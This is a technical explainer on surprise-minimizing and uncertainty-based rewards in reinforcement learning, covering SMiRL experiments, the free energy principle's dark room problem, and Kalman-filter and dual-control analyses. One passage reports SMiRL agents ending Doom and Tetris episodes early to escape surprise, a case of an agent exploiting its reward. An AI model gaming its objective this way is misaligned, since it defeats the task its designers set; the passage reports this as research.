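SMiRL, short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning, is the method that Rhinehart and colleagues adapted for their niche creation reward. Its basic version assumes that the agent sees the whole state, so states and observations are the same thing. The agent keeps a density model p_θ, which estimates how common each state has been so far in the current episode. After every action:

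1. The agent looks up the new state *s* in the model and receives the reward log p_θ(s), which is minus the surprise of that state.
2. It adds the state to its record and fits the model again.

An agent's average surprise is an upper bound on the entropy of the states it visits, so reducing average surprise lowers that bound.

The Tetris test uses a board four squares wide and ten high. For each square, the model stores the fraction of past boards on which that square was filled. If a square was filled on one board in 20, finding it empty gives a surprise of 0.07 bits and finding it filled gives 4.32 bits. The reward is the negative of the total surprise over all 40 squares. An agent can therefore score well by keeping the board nearly empty, which it can only do by completing rows.

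The same board can be familiar in one episode and surprising in another, so the board alone doesn't determine the reward. SMiRL therefore gives the policy the density model's parameters θ and the number of steps so far, along with the current state. The number of steps indicates how far the next state will shift the model, since the tenth state has a weight of 1/10 in the average and the 500th only 1/500. These additions, which the IC2 policy doesn't receive, make the task an ordinary decision process that standard algorithms can handle.

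The augmented state also lets the agent account for changes in its own expectations. A new shelter is surprising at first but becomes familiar if the agent stays there.

For camera images, Berseth and colleagues add a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short code, and fit the density model to the codes. The network keeps learning between episodes, so the reward for the same image changes during training. They report that this did not hurt the results.

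### What the SMiRL agents learned

After 3,000 rounds of training, the Tetris agent played almost perfectly and never lost. It did as well as an agent that was penalized for each loss. Two novelty-seeking agents built increasingly varied piles of blocks, and their scores got worse over time. In two scenes from the shooting game Doom, SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while boxes hit it.

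Berseth and colleagues also measured how unstable each world was by comparing the entropy of the states that different agents visited. The table shows how far the entropy for a novelty-seeking agent and for a SMiRL agent differed from that for an agent that moved at random. The figures are averages of three training runs, and their scale depends on the game.

| Game | Novelty-seeking minus random | SMiRL minus random |
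|---|---|---|
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 |
| Doom, TakeCover | −1.2 | −7.3 |
| Doom, DefendTheLine | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| Atari, Assault | +11.3 | −56.9 |
| Atari, Gravitar | +30.8 | −26.5 |
| Atari, Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 |
| Atari, RiverRaid | −5.5 | +5.8 |

In Tetris and Doom, the novelty-seeking agent found hardly more variety than the random one, because these games vary whatever the agent does. In Gravitar and Berzerk, it found much more than the random agent. Berseth and colleagues expect SMiRL to perform poorly in most Atari games, and in RiverRaid it failed even at its own objective of minimizing surprise. They chose their main test worlds because those worlds are unstable. The results therefore show what the objective can achieve in unstable worlds, but not how common such worlds are.

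Even in these worlds, SMiRL agents learned to end the game. In Doom, they finished each episode as soon as they could, which returned them to a familiar starting scene, so Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, agents quickly stacked their pieces in a single tower and lost after a few similar boards. The Tetris reward encourages this because it is the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, so playing longer can't raise the total. The researchers changed the rules so that a loss cleared the board but didn't end the episode. An unstable world therefore forces an agent to learn useful skills only if the agent can't escape by ending the episode.

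SMiRL also gives an agent no direct incentive to explore. In the HauntedHouse test, enemies chase the agent through a building with a safe room whose doors move each episode. An agent trained with SMiRL alone did not reach the safe room. With an added bonus for visiting new places, the agent learned to search for the doors. This led to more surprise early in the episode but much less later. The two rewards can work together because SMiRL measures surprise within one episode, while novelty bonuses usually compare a state with all past experience.

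SMiRL can also supplement a task reward. Berseth and colleagues found that adding it sped up learning and reduced falls in a walking task, where falling is both surprising and bad. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applies the same idea to simulated energy pricing. Adding the SMiRL reward with a weight of about 0.12 made energy use steadier than the task reward alone did.

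### From sensations to hidden states

For an agent that sees only part of the world, predictable observations are a sufficient goal only if they imply a predictable hidden state. Rhinehart and colleagues trace the argument for this implication to 2010 work by Friston and others. Friston and Ao (2011) explain the motivation in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*. An organism has to keep hidden states such as its temperature within narrow limits, but it can only infer these states from its senses, so it has to minimize the surprise of what it senses.

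The mathematical argument needs a link between the two entropies. Suppose that a hidden state *x* produces the observation o = g(x), that different states always produce different observations, and that the map *g* is smooth in both directions. Such a map is called a diffeomorphism. For continuous quantities, the entropies then differ only by how much *g* stretches or squeezes the states:

H(o) = H(x) + E[ log₂ |det g′(x)| ]

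For example, switching to a thermometer whose column rises twice as far per degree adds 1 bit to the entropy of the reading. Independent noise in the sensor can only raise H(o) further, which turns the equation into a bound:

**H(x) ≤ H(o) − E[ log₂ |det g′(x)| ]**

If the stretching term is constant, an agent can lower the upper bound on the hidden state's entropy by making its observations more predictable, without having to work out what that state is.

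Rhinehart and colleagues object that real agents violate the assumption about *g*, because they cannot perceive anything outside their field of view. If the goat is behind the agent, the camera image is the same whether the goat is in the field or in the woods, so no inverse map could recover the goat's position.

The assumption that the stretching term is constant can also fail. If an agent adjusts its thermometer so that the column moves half as far per degree, each temperature still has its own reading, so the map is still invertible. But the entropy of the readings falls by 1 bit, even though the temperature varies as much as before.

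A more general bound holds for any sensor. The previous section related expected belief entropy to predicted entropy, ambiguity and the entropy of the next observation. Rearranging that equation gives

predicted entropy = observation entropy + expected belief entropy − ambiguity

Ambiguity is never negative, so the predicted entropy of the hidden state can't exceed the sum of the first two terms on the right. *Embodied inference and spatial cognition* states that minimizing sensory entropy is therefore sufficient if little uncertainty about the hidden states remains, given the sensory states. That remaining uncertainty is the belief entropy, so an agent can safely minimize sensory entropy alone only if something else keeps its belief entropy low. In the four-cell world, an agent that hides has an observation entropy of 0 and a belief entropy of 2 bits. The upper bound on the entropy of the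 particle's position is then 2 bits, and the actual entropy equals that bound.

### Counting information as a cost

The conflict with belief entropy becomes clearest for a single observation. Information gain, as noted earlier, is the entropy of the next observation minus the ambiguity. Rearranged:

**entropy of the next observation = information gain + ambiguity**

The expected belief entropy is the predicted entropy minus the information gain. If nothing else changes, an observation that provides one more bit of information lowers the expected belief entropy by one bit and raises the observation entropy by one bit. Minimizing the entropy of the next observation therefore penalizes information that would reduce uncertainty about the hidden state.

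The machine from the first section, which is faulty with probability 0.1, shows the effect. Its operator can ignore the alarm or listen to it, and can also buy a better one that is right 99% of the time.

| Choice | Information gain | Ambiguity | Entropy of the next observation | Expected belief entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| Listen, 90% accurate | 0.21 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.68 bits | 0.26 bits |
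| Listen, 99% accurate | 0.41 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.49 bits | 0.06 bits |

An operator who wants a sharp belief buys the better of two alarms, while one who wants predictable observations ignores both. If forced to listen to one, the second operator would also choose the better alarm, because it removes more noise than it adds information. So the goal of predictable observations favours ignorance when the agent can stop observing, but not always.

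### The next observation and the whole episode

SMiRL instead reduces the entropy of observations pooled over an episode. Like visitation entropy, this pooled entropy is the sum of two terms, the average entropy of the agent's forecasts of each observation and the average divergence of those forecasts from their mean. Predictable change, such as the screen's alternation between black and white, adds only to the second term.

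To distinguish the objectives, suppose the particle in the four-cell world now moves through the cells in a fixed order, and the agent already knows the particle's position. The table shows the entropies, in bits, over a long episode.

| Action at every step | Next observation | Pooled observations | Belief | Visitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Watch | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

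An agent rewarded only for predicting its next observation, or only for having a sharp belief, has no preference among watching the particle, stopping it and looking away. A SMiRL agent avoids watching but has no preference between the other two. Only an agent that minimizes visitation entropy prefers stopping the particle, because if it looks away, it still knows that the particle is moving.

If every observation reveals the full state, the agent cannot look away. The pooled observation entropy then equals the visitation entropy, and SMiRL has the same goal as an agent rewarded for steady beliefs. At any single step, full observation keeps the belief entropy at zero, so a reward for a sharp belief gives the agent no guidance. Minimizing the entropy of the next observation does give it a reason to make the world more predictable, because that entropy equals the predicted entropy of the state.

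Seeking predictable observations and minimizing uncertainty about hidden states can lead to different behavior when the agent can choose what not to see. Rhinehart and colleagues found that SMiRL agents with a limited view often stayed in the empty room of TwoRoom, in tests described in a later section.

### The dark room problem

Critics of the free energy principle raised the same difficulty for living things. If animals act to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, but most animals play and explore. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

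Thornton presents the problem as a dilemma. If surprise depends on how often the agent has received each kind of raw sensory data, the agent can avoid it by shutting out the data, which would be very stupid behaviour. Measuring surprise relative to the agent's interpretation of the world removes the dark-room problem, but if the interpretation can be anything, the principle seems to be true by definition.

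Friston accepts that dark rooms minimize the plain entropy of sensations, but says that organisms minimize their average surprise given a model *m*, which includes their bodies and everything they have evolved to expect. An animal that expects a rich, stimulating environment finds a dark room surprising and leaves, but an animal that evolved to live in caves doesn't.

If q(o) is how often the agent receives each observation and p(o | m) is how often its model leads it to expect that observation, its average surprise is

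−Σ q(o) log₂ p(o | m) = H(q) + KL( q(o) ‖ p(o | m) )

A dark room makes the first term zero but can make the second term large. Suppose an animal expects darkness a third of the time and light the rest of the time:

| How the animal lives | Observation entropy | Divergence from expectations | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the dark | 0 | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| In the dark a third of the time | 0.92 bits | 0 | 0.92 bits |
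| Always in the light | 0 | 0.58 bits | 0.58 bits |

If an animal has expectations about how often each observation occurs, the dark room becomes its worst choice, as Friston says. But its best choice is still to stay in one room forever, now a lit one, even though it expects some darkness.

Friston's answer is that organisms live in a changing world, so their models have to include movement from one state to another. An animal that expects darkness after 16 hours of light would find endless light surprising too. Its model then has to contain its daily routine as well as its preferred surroundings, and it is the model that explains why the animal sleeps.

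Other defenders give much the same reply. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* calls the dark room problem a misunderstanding of the word "surprise" and gives the example of an innate aversion to dehydration. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* puts the expectations into the preferences of expected free energy. But critics have kept raising the objection. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* answers a version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, and *Controlled optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) responds to one by Sun and Firestone.

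### Where the expectations come from

The reply works as a defence of the free energy principle, but it requires dropping the claim that predictable observations are a sufficient goal, because two agents in the same place can both minimize surprise and still behave completely differently, depending on what they expect.

Thornton illustrates this with four camera robots at a football stadium, all of which see a patch of pink. The first expects the colours of ordinary solid objects and crashes into a barrier while trying to see the edge of the patch more clearly. The second expects images made of blobs and does nothing. The third expects texture, so it wanders until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth understands the world roughly as people do, realizes there is a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees.

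Friston replies that evolution, or a robot's designer, selects the model with the lowest average free energy, and that each environment has one best model, so the choice of expectations is not arbitrary. Clark doubts this because many different animals share the same woodland, and he can't see what in the theory determines which niche to consider or how long a period to average over.

Selecting models by their average surprise has a further problem. An agent that expects darkness and stays in the dark has no surprise, so no other agent can do better. Friston answers that such an agent must also be able to survive there: "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist." He says the tautology is deliberate and compares it to the one in natural selection. But then the need for food, rather than the predictability of darkness, explains why most animals leave the room. Friston could count hunger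 as a surprising sensation, but only for an animal that already expects to be well fed.

Clark concludes that the reply still leaves us to explain how we became creatures that don't seek out dark rooms. He accepts that competition between models may be part of the explanation, but isn't convinced that it accounts for every important feature of the mind. Friston also concedes that the principle has to be worked out separately for each application, just as the principle of least action in physics doesn't by itself describe a planet's path.

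A robot has no evolutionary history, so its designer has to provide its expectations. In SMiRL, Berseth and colleagues do this by putting pictures of a chosen Tetris pattern, such as a checkerboard, into the agent's record before the episode starts. The agent then arranges its pieces to resemble that pattern. The pictures play the same role as preferences in active inference, and the resulting behaviour comes from the designer's choice of pattern.

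Such expectations can also weaken, because a SMiRL agent keeps updating its record. Suppose a designer starts the record with 90 images of a lit room and 10 of a dark one. When the agent first enters the dark room, its surprise is 3.32 bits. After 80 steps in the dark, its surprise falls to 1 bit, and after 800 steps to 0.15 bits, the same as for the lit room at the start. Friston's reply would apply to such an agent only if the designer also stopped it from getting used to the dark.

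## When reducing uncertainty requires controlling the environment

An agent can become more certain of a hidden state by observing it better or by making it easier to predict. Whether it needs to control the environment depends on how its reward measures uncertainty, how much its sensors cover, and what its actions can change.

### Six rewards in the four-cell world

In the four-cell world, the agent can hide from the randomly jumping particle, watch it or stop it. The table covers the five belief-based rewards from the section on steady beliefs, plus a reward for a predictable next observation. It gives the average of each reward per step, in bits, once the start of the episode no longer matters. The figures come from applying the definitions to the example, not from an experiment.

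| Reward | Hide | Watch | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable next observation | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Certainty | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Niche creation | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| IC2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | −2 | 0 | 0 |

Every row contains a tie. In the new row, hiding ties with stopping because the agent sees exactly what it expects, either a blank wall or a particle that never moves. They also tie for information gain, since neither shows the agent anything new. Certainty has a tie because it doesn't measure change, and IC2 has one because it doesn't measure vagueness. Under niche creation, hiding and watching tie for last because the average belief covers all four cells in both cases.

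The tie in the last row is a coincidence. The particle's next cell doesn't depend on its present one, so the agent's forecast at each step is as spread out as its average belief over the episode. The information the agent gains by looking therefore exactly offsets the penalty for change. If the particle usually stays in its cell, the agent learns less from each look, but the particle still visits all four cells in the long run.

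The next table shows how much more the agent earns per step by stopping a particle than by watching it, for three kinds of movement. The first particle jumps at random. The "sluggish" particle stays put with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other three cells. The cycling particle moves through the cells in a fixed order that the agent knows.

| Reward | Random | Sluggish | Cycling |
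|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable next observation | 2 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Certainty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | −2 | −0.63 | 0 |
| Niche creation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| IC2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | 0 | 1.37 | 2 |

Oddly, adding information gain to niche creation gives the agent the strongest reason to stop a particle it can already predict and no reason to stop one it can't. Under the certainty reward, how the particle moves makes no difference, because an agent that can always see the particle never needs to predict it.

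### Two particles and one view

To maximize the certainty reward, the agent needs to control its environment when it can't observe everything at once. Suppose two particles jump randomly, each within its own four-cell room. The agent can look into only one room at a time, and can stop only the particle in that room.

After each jump, the two positions together are uncertain by 4 bits. A look into one room can show the particle in any of four cells, so it provides at most 2 bits. In general, an observation can't provide more information than its own entropy, and that entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of different things the agent might observe. This sets a floor:

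**expected belief entropy ≥ predicted entropy − log₂(number of possible observations)**

If the floor is above zero, looking alone can't make the agent certain. It has to lower the predicted entropy, which means making the world easier to predict. In the two rooms, the long-run figures in bits are:

| Behaviour | Predicted entropy | Information gain | Belief entropy | Visitation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
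| Look into neither room | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Watch one room | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Stop one particle, watch the other | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Stop both particles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Watching leaves 2 bits of belief entropy at every step, while stopping both particles leaves none. So watching and stopping did equally well in the one-particle world only because the agent could see everything.

Rhinehart and colleagues make the same argument about TwoRoom, where the agent can rarely see both particles at once. Once it has tagged them, it knows where they are even when it can't see them.

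But an agent maximizing the certainty reward needs only enough control to make up for its limited view. Stopping one particle and watching the other also brings the belief entropy to zero. With ten rooms, the agent would have to stop nine particles and could leave the tenth alone, whereas an agent that minimizes visitation entropy would stop all ten.

The certainty agent can reach zero uncertainty without any increase along the way. While it watches room A, it has 2 bits of uncertainty about room B. If it stops the particle in A and then walks to B, it still knows where A's particle is, so its uncertainty stays at 2 bits during the walk and falls to 0 when it arrives. If it left without stopping the particle, its uncertainty would rise to 4 bits and stay there until it could see into a room again.

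Looking back and forth between rooms can partly replace control if the world changes slowly. It doesn't help with randomly jumping particles, because the agent's knowledge of a room is out of date one step after it looks away. With two sluggish particles, an agent that switches rooms at every step has 0.63 bits of uncertainty, compared with 2 bits if it keeps watching the same room. It could reduce its uncertainty further by stopping one of the particles.

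Noise limits an agent's sensing too. Suppose one randomly jumping particle is always in view, but the sensor reports the right cell only nine times in ten and one of the other three cells otherwise. An agent that only watches has 0.63 bits of uncertainty at every step, because each jump makes the earlier readings useless. If the agent stops the particle, it can combine readings. Two readings that agree make it 99.6% sure of the cell, and its uncertainty approaches zero as it takes more.

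Rhinehart and colleagues remark that the certainty reward leads only to active state estimation unless the environment contains sources of uncertainty other than the robot's own state. The unpredictable particle in the one-particle world is such a source, but an agent that can see it clearly has no need to stop it. For control to be necessary, the source must also produce more uncertainty than the agent's sensors can remove.

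### Change that the agent can foresee

Now suppose the particle in room B moves through its cells in a fixed order, while the one in room A still jumps at random. The agent needs to look into room B only once. After that, it can watch room A and work out where the other particle is. Its belief entropy is zero even though it has not stopped either particle and can see only one room at a time.

Rhinehart and colleagues describe the certainty reward as "agnostic to predictable changes", and it behaves that way in this example. The niche creation reward penalizes predictable changes because they add to the visitation entropy. If the agent watches room A and leaves room B alone, the visitation entropy is 4 bits, 2 of which come from the cycling particle. The agent can remove those 2 bits only by stopping the particle, even though doing so gives it no new information and makes nothing easier to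 predict.

The certainty reward gives an agent a reason to stop a cycling particle unless the cycle is very reliable or the agent can check it often. Suppose the particle in room B fails to move on 1% of steps. One step after looking, the agent's uncertainty about its position is just 0.08 bits. After 100 steps without another look, the possible missed moves have raised that to about 1.8 bits, almost as much as for a particle that jumps at random. An agent that is busy watching room A then has a reason to stop the particle in room B as well.

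### When the agent can only push

Stopping a particle is an unusually powerful action because it removes the randomness of the particle's movement. Many machines can only push things, which leaves that randomness in place. A motor, for example, moves a cart along a track, but the cart still rolls and shakes by the same unpredictable amount.

Pushing the cart doesn't make the agent more certain where the cart is. If the agent knows the cart's position to within a metre and pushes it two metres to the left, it still knows the position only to within a metre, because every position the cart might be in moves by the same two metres. There is no wall to bring different positions together, as there was in the corridor.

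The standard model of such machines is a linear-Gaussian system with additive control. For a single quantity *x*, such as the cart's position, a simple version is:

- x′ = x + u + process noise with variance *Q*
- o = x′ + sensor noise with variance *R*

Here *u* is the push and *o* the observation. The agent's belief is a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *P*. The Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for updating such a belief, changes the variance in two stages:

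- forecast: P⁻ = P + Q
- after the observation: P′ = P⁻R / (P⁻ + R)

The push appears in neither formula. It changes the mean of the belief but not its width, and the entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width. With *P*, *Q* and *R* all equal to 1, the forecast variance *P⁻* is 2 and the variance after the observation is 0.67, however hard the agent pushes. The information gain is ½ log₂(1 + *P⁻*/*R*), or 0.79 bits. Over time, the variance after each observation settles at 0.62.

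Belief entropy, information gain and the entropy of the next observation are therefore the same for every action, so an agent rewarded for any of them has no reason to prefer one action to another. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021) prove that information gain is the same for every action in such systems with any number of dimensions. Their paper, *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, aims to correct the common assumption in active inference that minimizing expected free energy always makes an agent explore.

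They do find one exception for additive control, when the agent can choose how noisy its pushes are. In one of their two-dimensional tests, a push that moves the state straight to its goal and a push that leaves it in place both provide 2 bits of information. Doubling the variance of the random part of either push raises the information gain to 2.32 bits. The noisier push creates more uncertainty for the observation to remove, but the observation doesn't remove all of it. Calculating the belief entropy from their settings shows that the agent ends up 0.09 bits less certain. As with rolling the die, an agent that seeks information would choose the noisier push, while one that seeks certainty would choose the steadier one.

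### Actions that stretch or shrink differences

Koudahl and colleagues also study multiplicative control, in which the agent's action multiplies the state instead of adding to it. A brake is a rough example because it reduces a high speed by more than a low one, which brings the possible speeds closer together. Multiplying by a number above 1 moves the possible states further apart.

Their test uses a two-dimensional state in which each component starts with a variance of 1, and the process noise and sensor noise also have a variance of 1. The information gains below are their results converted to bits, and the variances follow from these settings.

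| Action multiplies the state by | Forecast variance | Information gain | Variance after the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 bits | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.58 bits | 0.67 |
| 10 | 101 | 6.67 bits | 0.99 |
| 100 | 10,001 | 13.29 bits | 1.00 |

An agent that maximizes information gain multiplies the state by 100, while one that minimizes belief entropy multiplies it by 0.1, which brings the possible states closer together before the agent looks. This is the same choice as between watching the particle and stopping it, and it arises again because the action can now change the width of the belief.

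The sensor alone keeps the variance at or below 1, however uncertain the agent was beforehand. The largest factor therefore gives the agent 12 bits more information than the smallest but leaves it only 1 bit less certain.

Koudahl and colleagues go further and conclude that an agent minimizing the full expected free energy doesn't explore in linear-Gaussian systems under either kind of control. They write expected free energy as risk plus ambiguity. Ambiguity depends only on the sensor noise, which is fixed, so only risk can affect the agent's choice.

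In their test of this claim, the agent can multiply the state by 1, 2, 3 or 4. Multiplying by 3 would bring the mean of its forecast exactly to the goal, but the agent prefers to multiply by 2 because a larger factor spreads the forecast more widely than its preferences allow.

This conclusion holds for additive control with fixed noise. For multiplicative control, it depends on how one splits expected free energy into terms. In the same test, information gain rises from 1.6 bits for the smallest factor to 4.2 bits for the largest, so the other way of writing expected free energy includes an information term that does vary. The two forms always give the same total. Here the penalty for departing from the preferences outweighs the information gain, which can be described either as a lack of curiosity or as curiosity outweighed by a stronger motive.

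### Steering and probing

Decades before active inference existed, control engineers asked when an action can improve an agent's knowledge. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) traces the question to Feldbaum's work in the early 1960s. Feldbaum pointed out that a controller of an uncertain process has to steer it towards a goal and may also have to probe it, disturbing it on purpose to learn how to steer better. He called this combination dual control.

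In 1974 Bar-Shalom and Tse asked when a controller can ignore the job of reducing uncertainty. They described a control as having no dual effect if past actions don't affect the size of the errors in the agent's estimate. The agent can then use *certainty equivalence*, which means acting as if its best estimate were the truth. In a linear-Gaussian system with costs that grow with the square of the error, this is the best possible policy. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) cautions that a popular textbook claims the principle "without qualification" but proves it only for linear control laws.

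Bar-Shalom and Tse also argued the converse, that certainty equivalence can be the best policy only if there is no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel later found a mistake in that argument and gave a counterexample. So when there is a dual effect, an action can change what the agent will know, but that knowledge may not help with the task.

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study this difference in a very simple system. The hidden state is an unknown fixed number θ that describes how strongly a device responds to its input, like the power of a heater. The agent chooses an input *u* and observes

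y = θu + noise

If the noise has a variance of 1 and the agent's belief about θ has variance *P*, the variance after an observation with input *u* is P / (1 + Pu²). When *P* is 1, an input of 0 leaves the variance unchanged, an input of 1 halves it, and an input of 2 reduces it to 0.2. An agent rewarded only for certainty about θ would always use the strongest input available, because its reward does not penalize the disturbance.

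The value of information to an ordinary controller depends on the controller's future costs. Suppose the expected future cost is m² + P, where *m* is the agent's estimate of the hidden state and *P* is the variance of the estimate's error. An observation that lowers *P* by η also moves *m*, in a direction the agent can't predict, and the variance of that movement is η. The expected value of m² therefore rises by η, and the expected total stays the same. Learning has no value in this case, even though the agent's input affects what it learns.

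Wang and colleagues show that, within a broad class, the future costs with this property are those that equal the average of some function of θ over the agent's belief. Such costs depend on the value of θ but not on how well the agent knows it. They are linear in the belief, which is also why an ordinary reward can't reward an agent for being certain. Entropy isn't linear in the belief, so an agent rewarded for low belief entropy values the observation even when an ordinary controller would not. Their result covers a single decision, and they leave open when certainty equivalence is the best policy for a whole run.

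When information does have value, a controller that never probes can do badly. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a system in which the hidden state keeps changing and the strength of the sensor's signal is proportional to the action. A controller that acts on its best estimate can get stuck in this system. When the estimate is near zero, the controller barely acts, so it gets almost no signal and its estimate stays near zero.

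They compare this certainty-equivalent controller with one that follows a fixed plan without using observations, and with the best possible policy. The results depend on a number *q*, which measures how much the information from the controller's ordinary actions improves its later observations:

| Information strength *q* | Advantage of certainty equivalence over a fixed plan | Advantage of the best policy over a fixed plan |
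|---|---|---|
| Low | stays bounded | stays bounded |
| Intermediate | stays bounded | grows in proportion to the length of the run |
| High | grows in proportion to the length of the run | grows in proportion to the length of the run |

In the intermediate range of *q*, Maynard-Zhang and colleagues construct a policy that occasionally takes a larger action just to get a clear reading. Its savings in control cost over a certainty-equivalent controller grow steadily with time. When *q* is low, observations are too weak to be worth collecting, and when *q* is high, ordinary actions already provide enough information. The detailed results are for systems with one state variable, and the conditions that define the three ranges leave gaps between them.

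A linear system can still have a dual effect, depending on how measurements reach the controller. *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (2014) gives an example in which measurements first pass through an encoder.

### Sensors that work better in some places

Corva connects dual control to active inference. If an agent's actions can't change the width of its belief, every action is equally informative, which is the situation Bar-Shalom and Tse's condition describes. Letting the sensor's accuracy depend on the state is enough to restore the incentive to seek information. For example, a camera captures nearby objects more clearly than distant ones.

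In his example, *P*, *Q* and the basic sensor noise are all 1 and the agent's estimate starts at 0, as in the cart example. But the noise variance is now 1 + x², so the sensor gets noisier as the state moves away from zero. The agent can leave the state where it is or push it to 2.

| | Leave it at 0 | Push it to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast variance | 2 | 2 |
| Sensor noise variance | 1 | 5 |
| Variance after the observation | 0.67 | 1.43 |
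| Information gain | 0.55 nats (0.79 bits) | 0.17 nats (0.24 bits) |

The push moves the state to where the sensor works poorly, so the agent learns roughly a third as much. Because the forecast variance is the same for both actions, information gain and belief entropy rank them the same way, as they do in sensor management.

This gives an agent that seeks certainty a different reason to control the environment than the one in the two rooms. If *x* is the distance between a goat and a camera, the agent should keep the goat near the camera. This makes the goat easier to see, not easier to predict, so carrying the camera after the goat would work just as well.

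Corva proves that no Kalman filter with sensor noise fixed in advance can reproduce such an agent's beliefs if the agent can move to places where the noise differs. With a single sensor reading per step, this implies that some actions are more informative than others. With several readings, the actions can still be equally informative. For example, if moving changes the noise variances of the agent's two sensors from 1 and 2 to 2 and 1, the agent learns different things in the two places but gains the same number of bits.

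The figures also depend on the agent evaluating the sensor noise only at the state's predicted position, which is a simplification because the state could be some distance away. With a forecast variance of 2, the average noise variance is 3 if the agent leaves the state at 0, and 7 if it pushes it to 2. The information gains are then 0.26 and 0.13 nats, so staying is still better, but by a factor of two instead of three. Corva argues that the theorem also holds for this averaging rule. He doesn't determine how far either rule is from an exact calculation, or whether the exact belief would show a dual effect in the strict sense.

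He also built a T-maze to show the effect on behaviour. The agent starts out believing that the reward is probably in one arm, and a cue in that arm shows the reward's true location. One version of the agent models the cue as sharper at close range. It reads the cue, learns that the reward is in the other arm and crosses over. The other assumes that the cue is as unclear everywhere as from the starting point, and it stays in the wrong arm.

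Both versions go to the cue because their preferences already draw them to that arm. The test therefore shows the benefit of an accurate sensor model, but not that curiosity led the agent to the cue. When Corva moves the cue away from that route, the agent's score includes a pull of 1.72 nats towards it, but its preferences pull the other way by 4.49 nats. Because the agent plans only one step ahead, its first move follows its preferences. He suggests that planning further ahead might change this but has not tested it.

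Corva describes the sensor side of the problem as unexplored in active inference, but *Planning to avoid ambiguous states through Gaussian approximations to non-linear sensors* (Kouw, 2024) had already covered a closely related case, in which a robot has to pass a station that measures its angle and distance. The sensor noise is the same everywhere, but close to the station a small step can change the angle a lot, so a robot that is slightly wrong about its position can misread the measurement and lose track of where it is.

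Whether the robot takes this into account depends on how it approximates the sensor's response. If it uses a straight line around its predicted position, the ambiguity term in expected free energy is the same everywhere. If it also includes the curvature, the ambiguity rises near the station. The extra ambiguity comes from the robot's allowance for its own approximation error, since the real noise hasn't changed. In 100 simulated runs, the robot with this term took the widest path around the station and had the smoothest average route. Robots without it lost track of their position in some runs.

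When the sensor is nonlinear, information gain can vary even if ambiguity is constant. Near the station, the same uncertainty about position produces a wider range of angles, which raises the entropy of the next observation. The agent therefore expects to learn more there, even with the linear approximation. Additive control makes every action equally informative only if the sensor is linear and its noise is fixed.

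### Keeping the estimate in one place

Even with a linear sensor and additive control, visitation entropy gives the agent a reason to act. A push can shift the centre of each belief, though not its width, and visitation entropy depends on how far the beliefs move during an episode.

This is easiest to see by fitting one bell curve to the average of all the beliefs in an episode. Rhinehart and colleagues use a fit of this kind in one of their tests, to measure how much a box moves. If the belief at step *t* has mean mₜ and variance Pₜ, and m̄ is the average of the means, the variance of the fitted curve is

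**V = average of Pₜ + average of (mₜ − m̄)²**

Its entropy is ½ log₂(2πeV), so a smaller *V* means a lower visitation entropy. In a linear-Gaussian system, the Kalman filter fixes the first term in advance, but the agent can reduce the second term, the spread of the means, by steering.

In the cart example, process noise and sensor noise each have variance 1. Once the filter has settled, each belief has a variance of 0.62. If the agent leaves the cart alone, the cart drifts at random, and so does the agent's estimate of its position. Over 100 steps, the belief means have an average spread of about 16.7, which gives a *V* of about 17.3.

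If the agent instead pushes its estimate back to zero after every observation, the spread falls to about 1 and *V* to about 1.6. This lowers the fitted entropy by about 1.7 bits, but the agent is no more certain of the cart's position at any step.

Better observations help the agent steer. With the same policy, *V* would be about 3.7 if the sensor noise had a variance of 10, and about 1 if the sensor were perfect. An agent that minimizes visitation entropy therefore also benefits from information, although here it uses that information only to keep the cart still. If the sensor worked better in some places than in others, as in Corva's example, the agent would have a reason to hold the cart where the sensor worked best.

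In this system, three of the six rewards (certainty, information gain and a predictable next observation) don't depend on what the agent does. The other three (niche creation, IC2, and niche creation plus information gain) favour the same behaviour because they differ only by constants. IC2's failure to penalize vague beliefs doesn't matter here, since the agent can't choose how vague its beliefs are.

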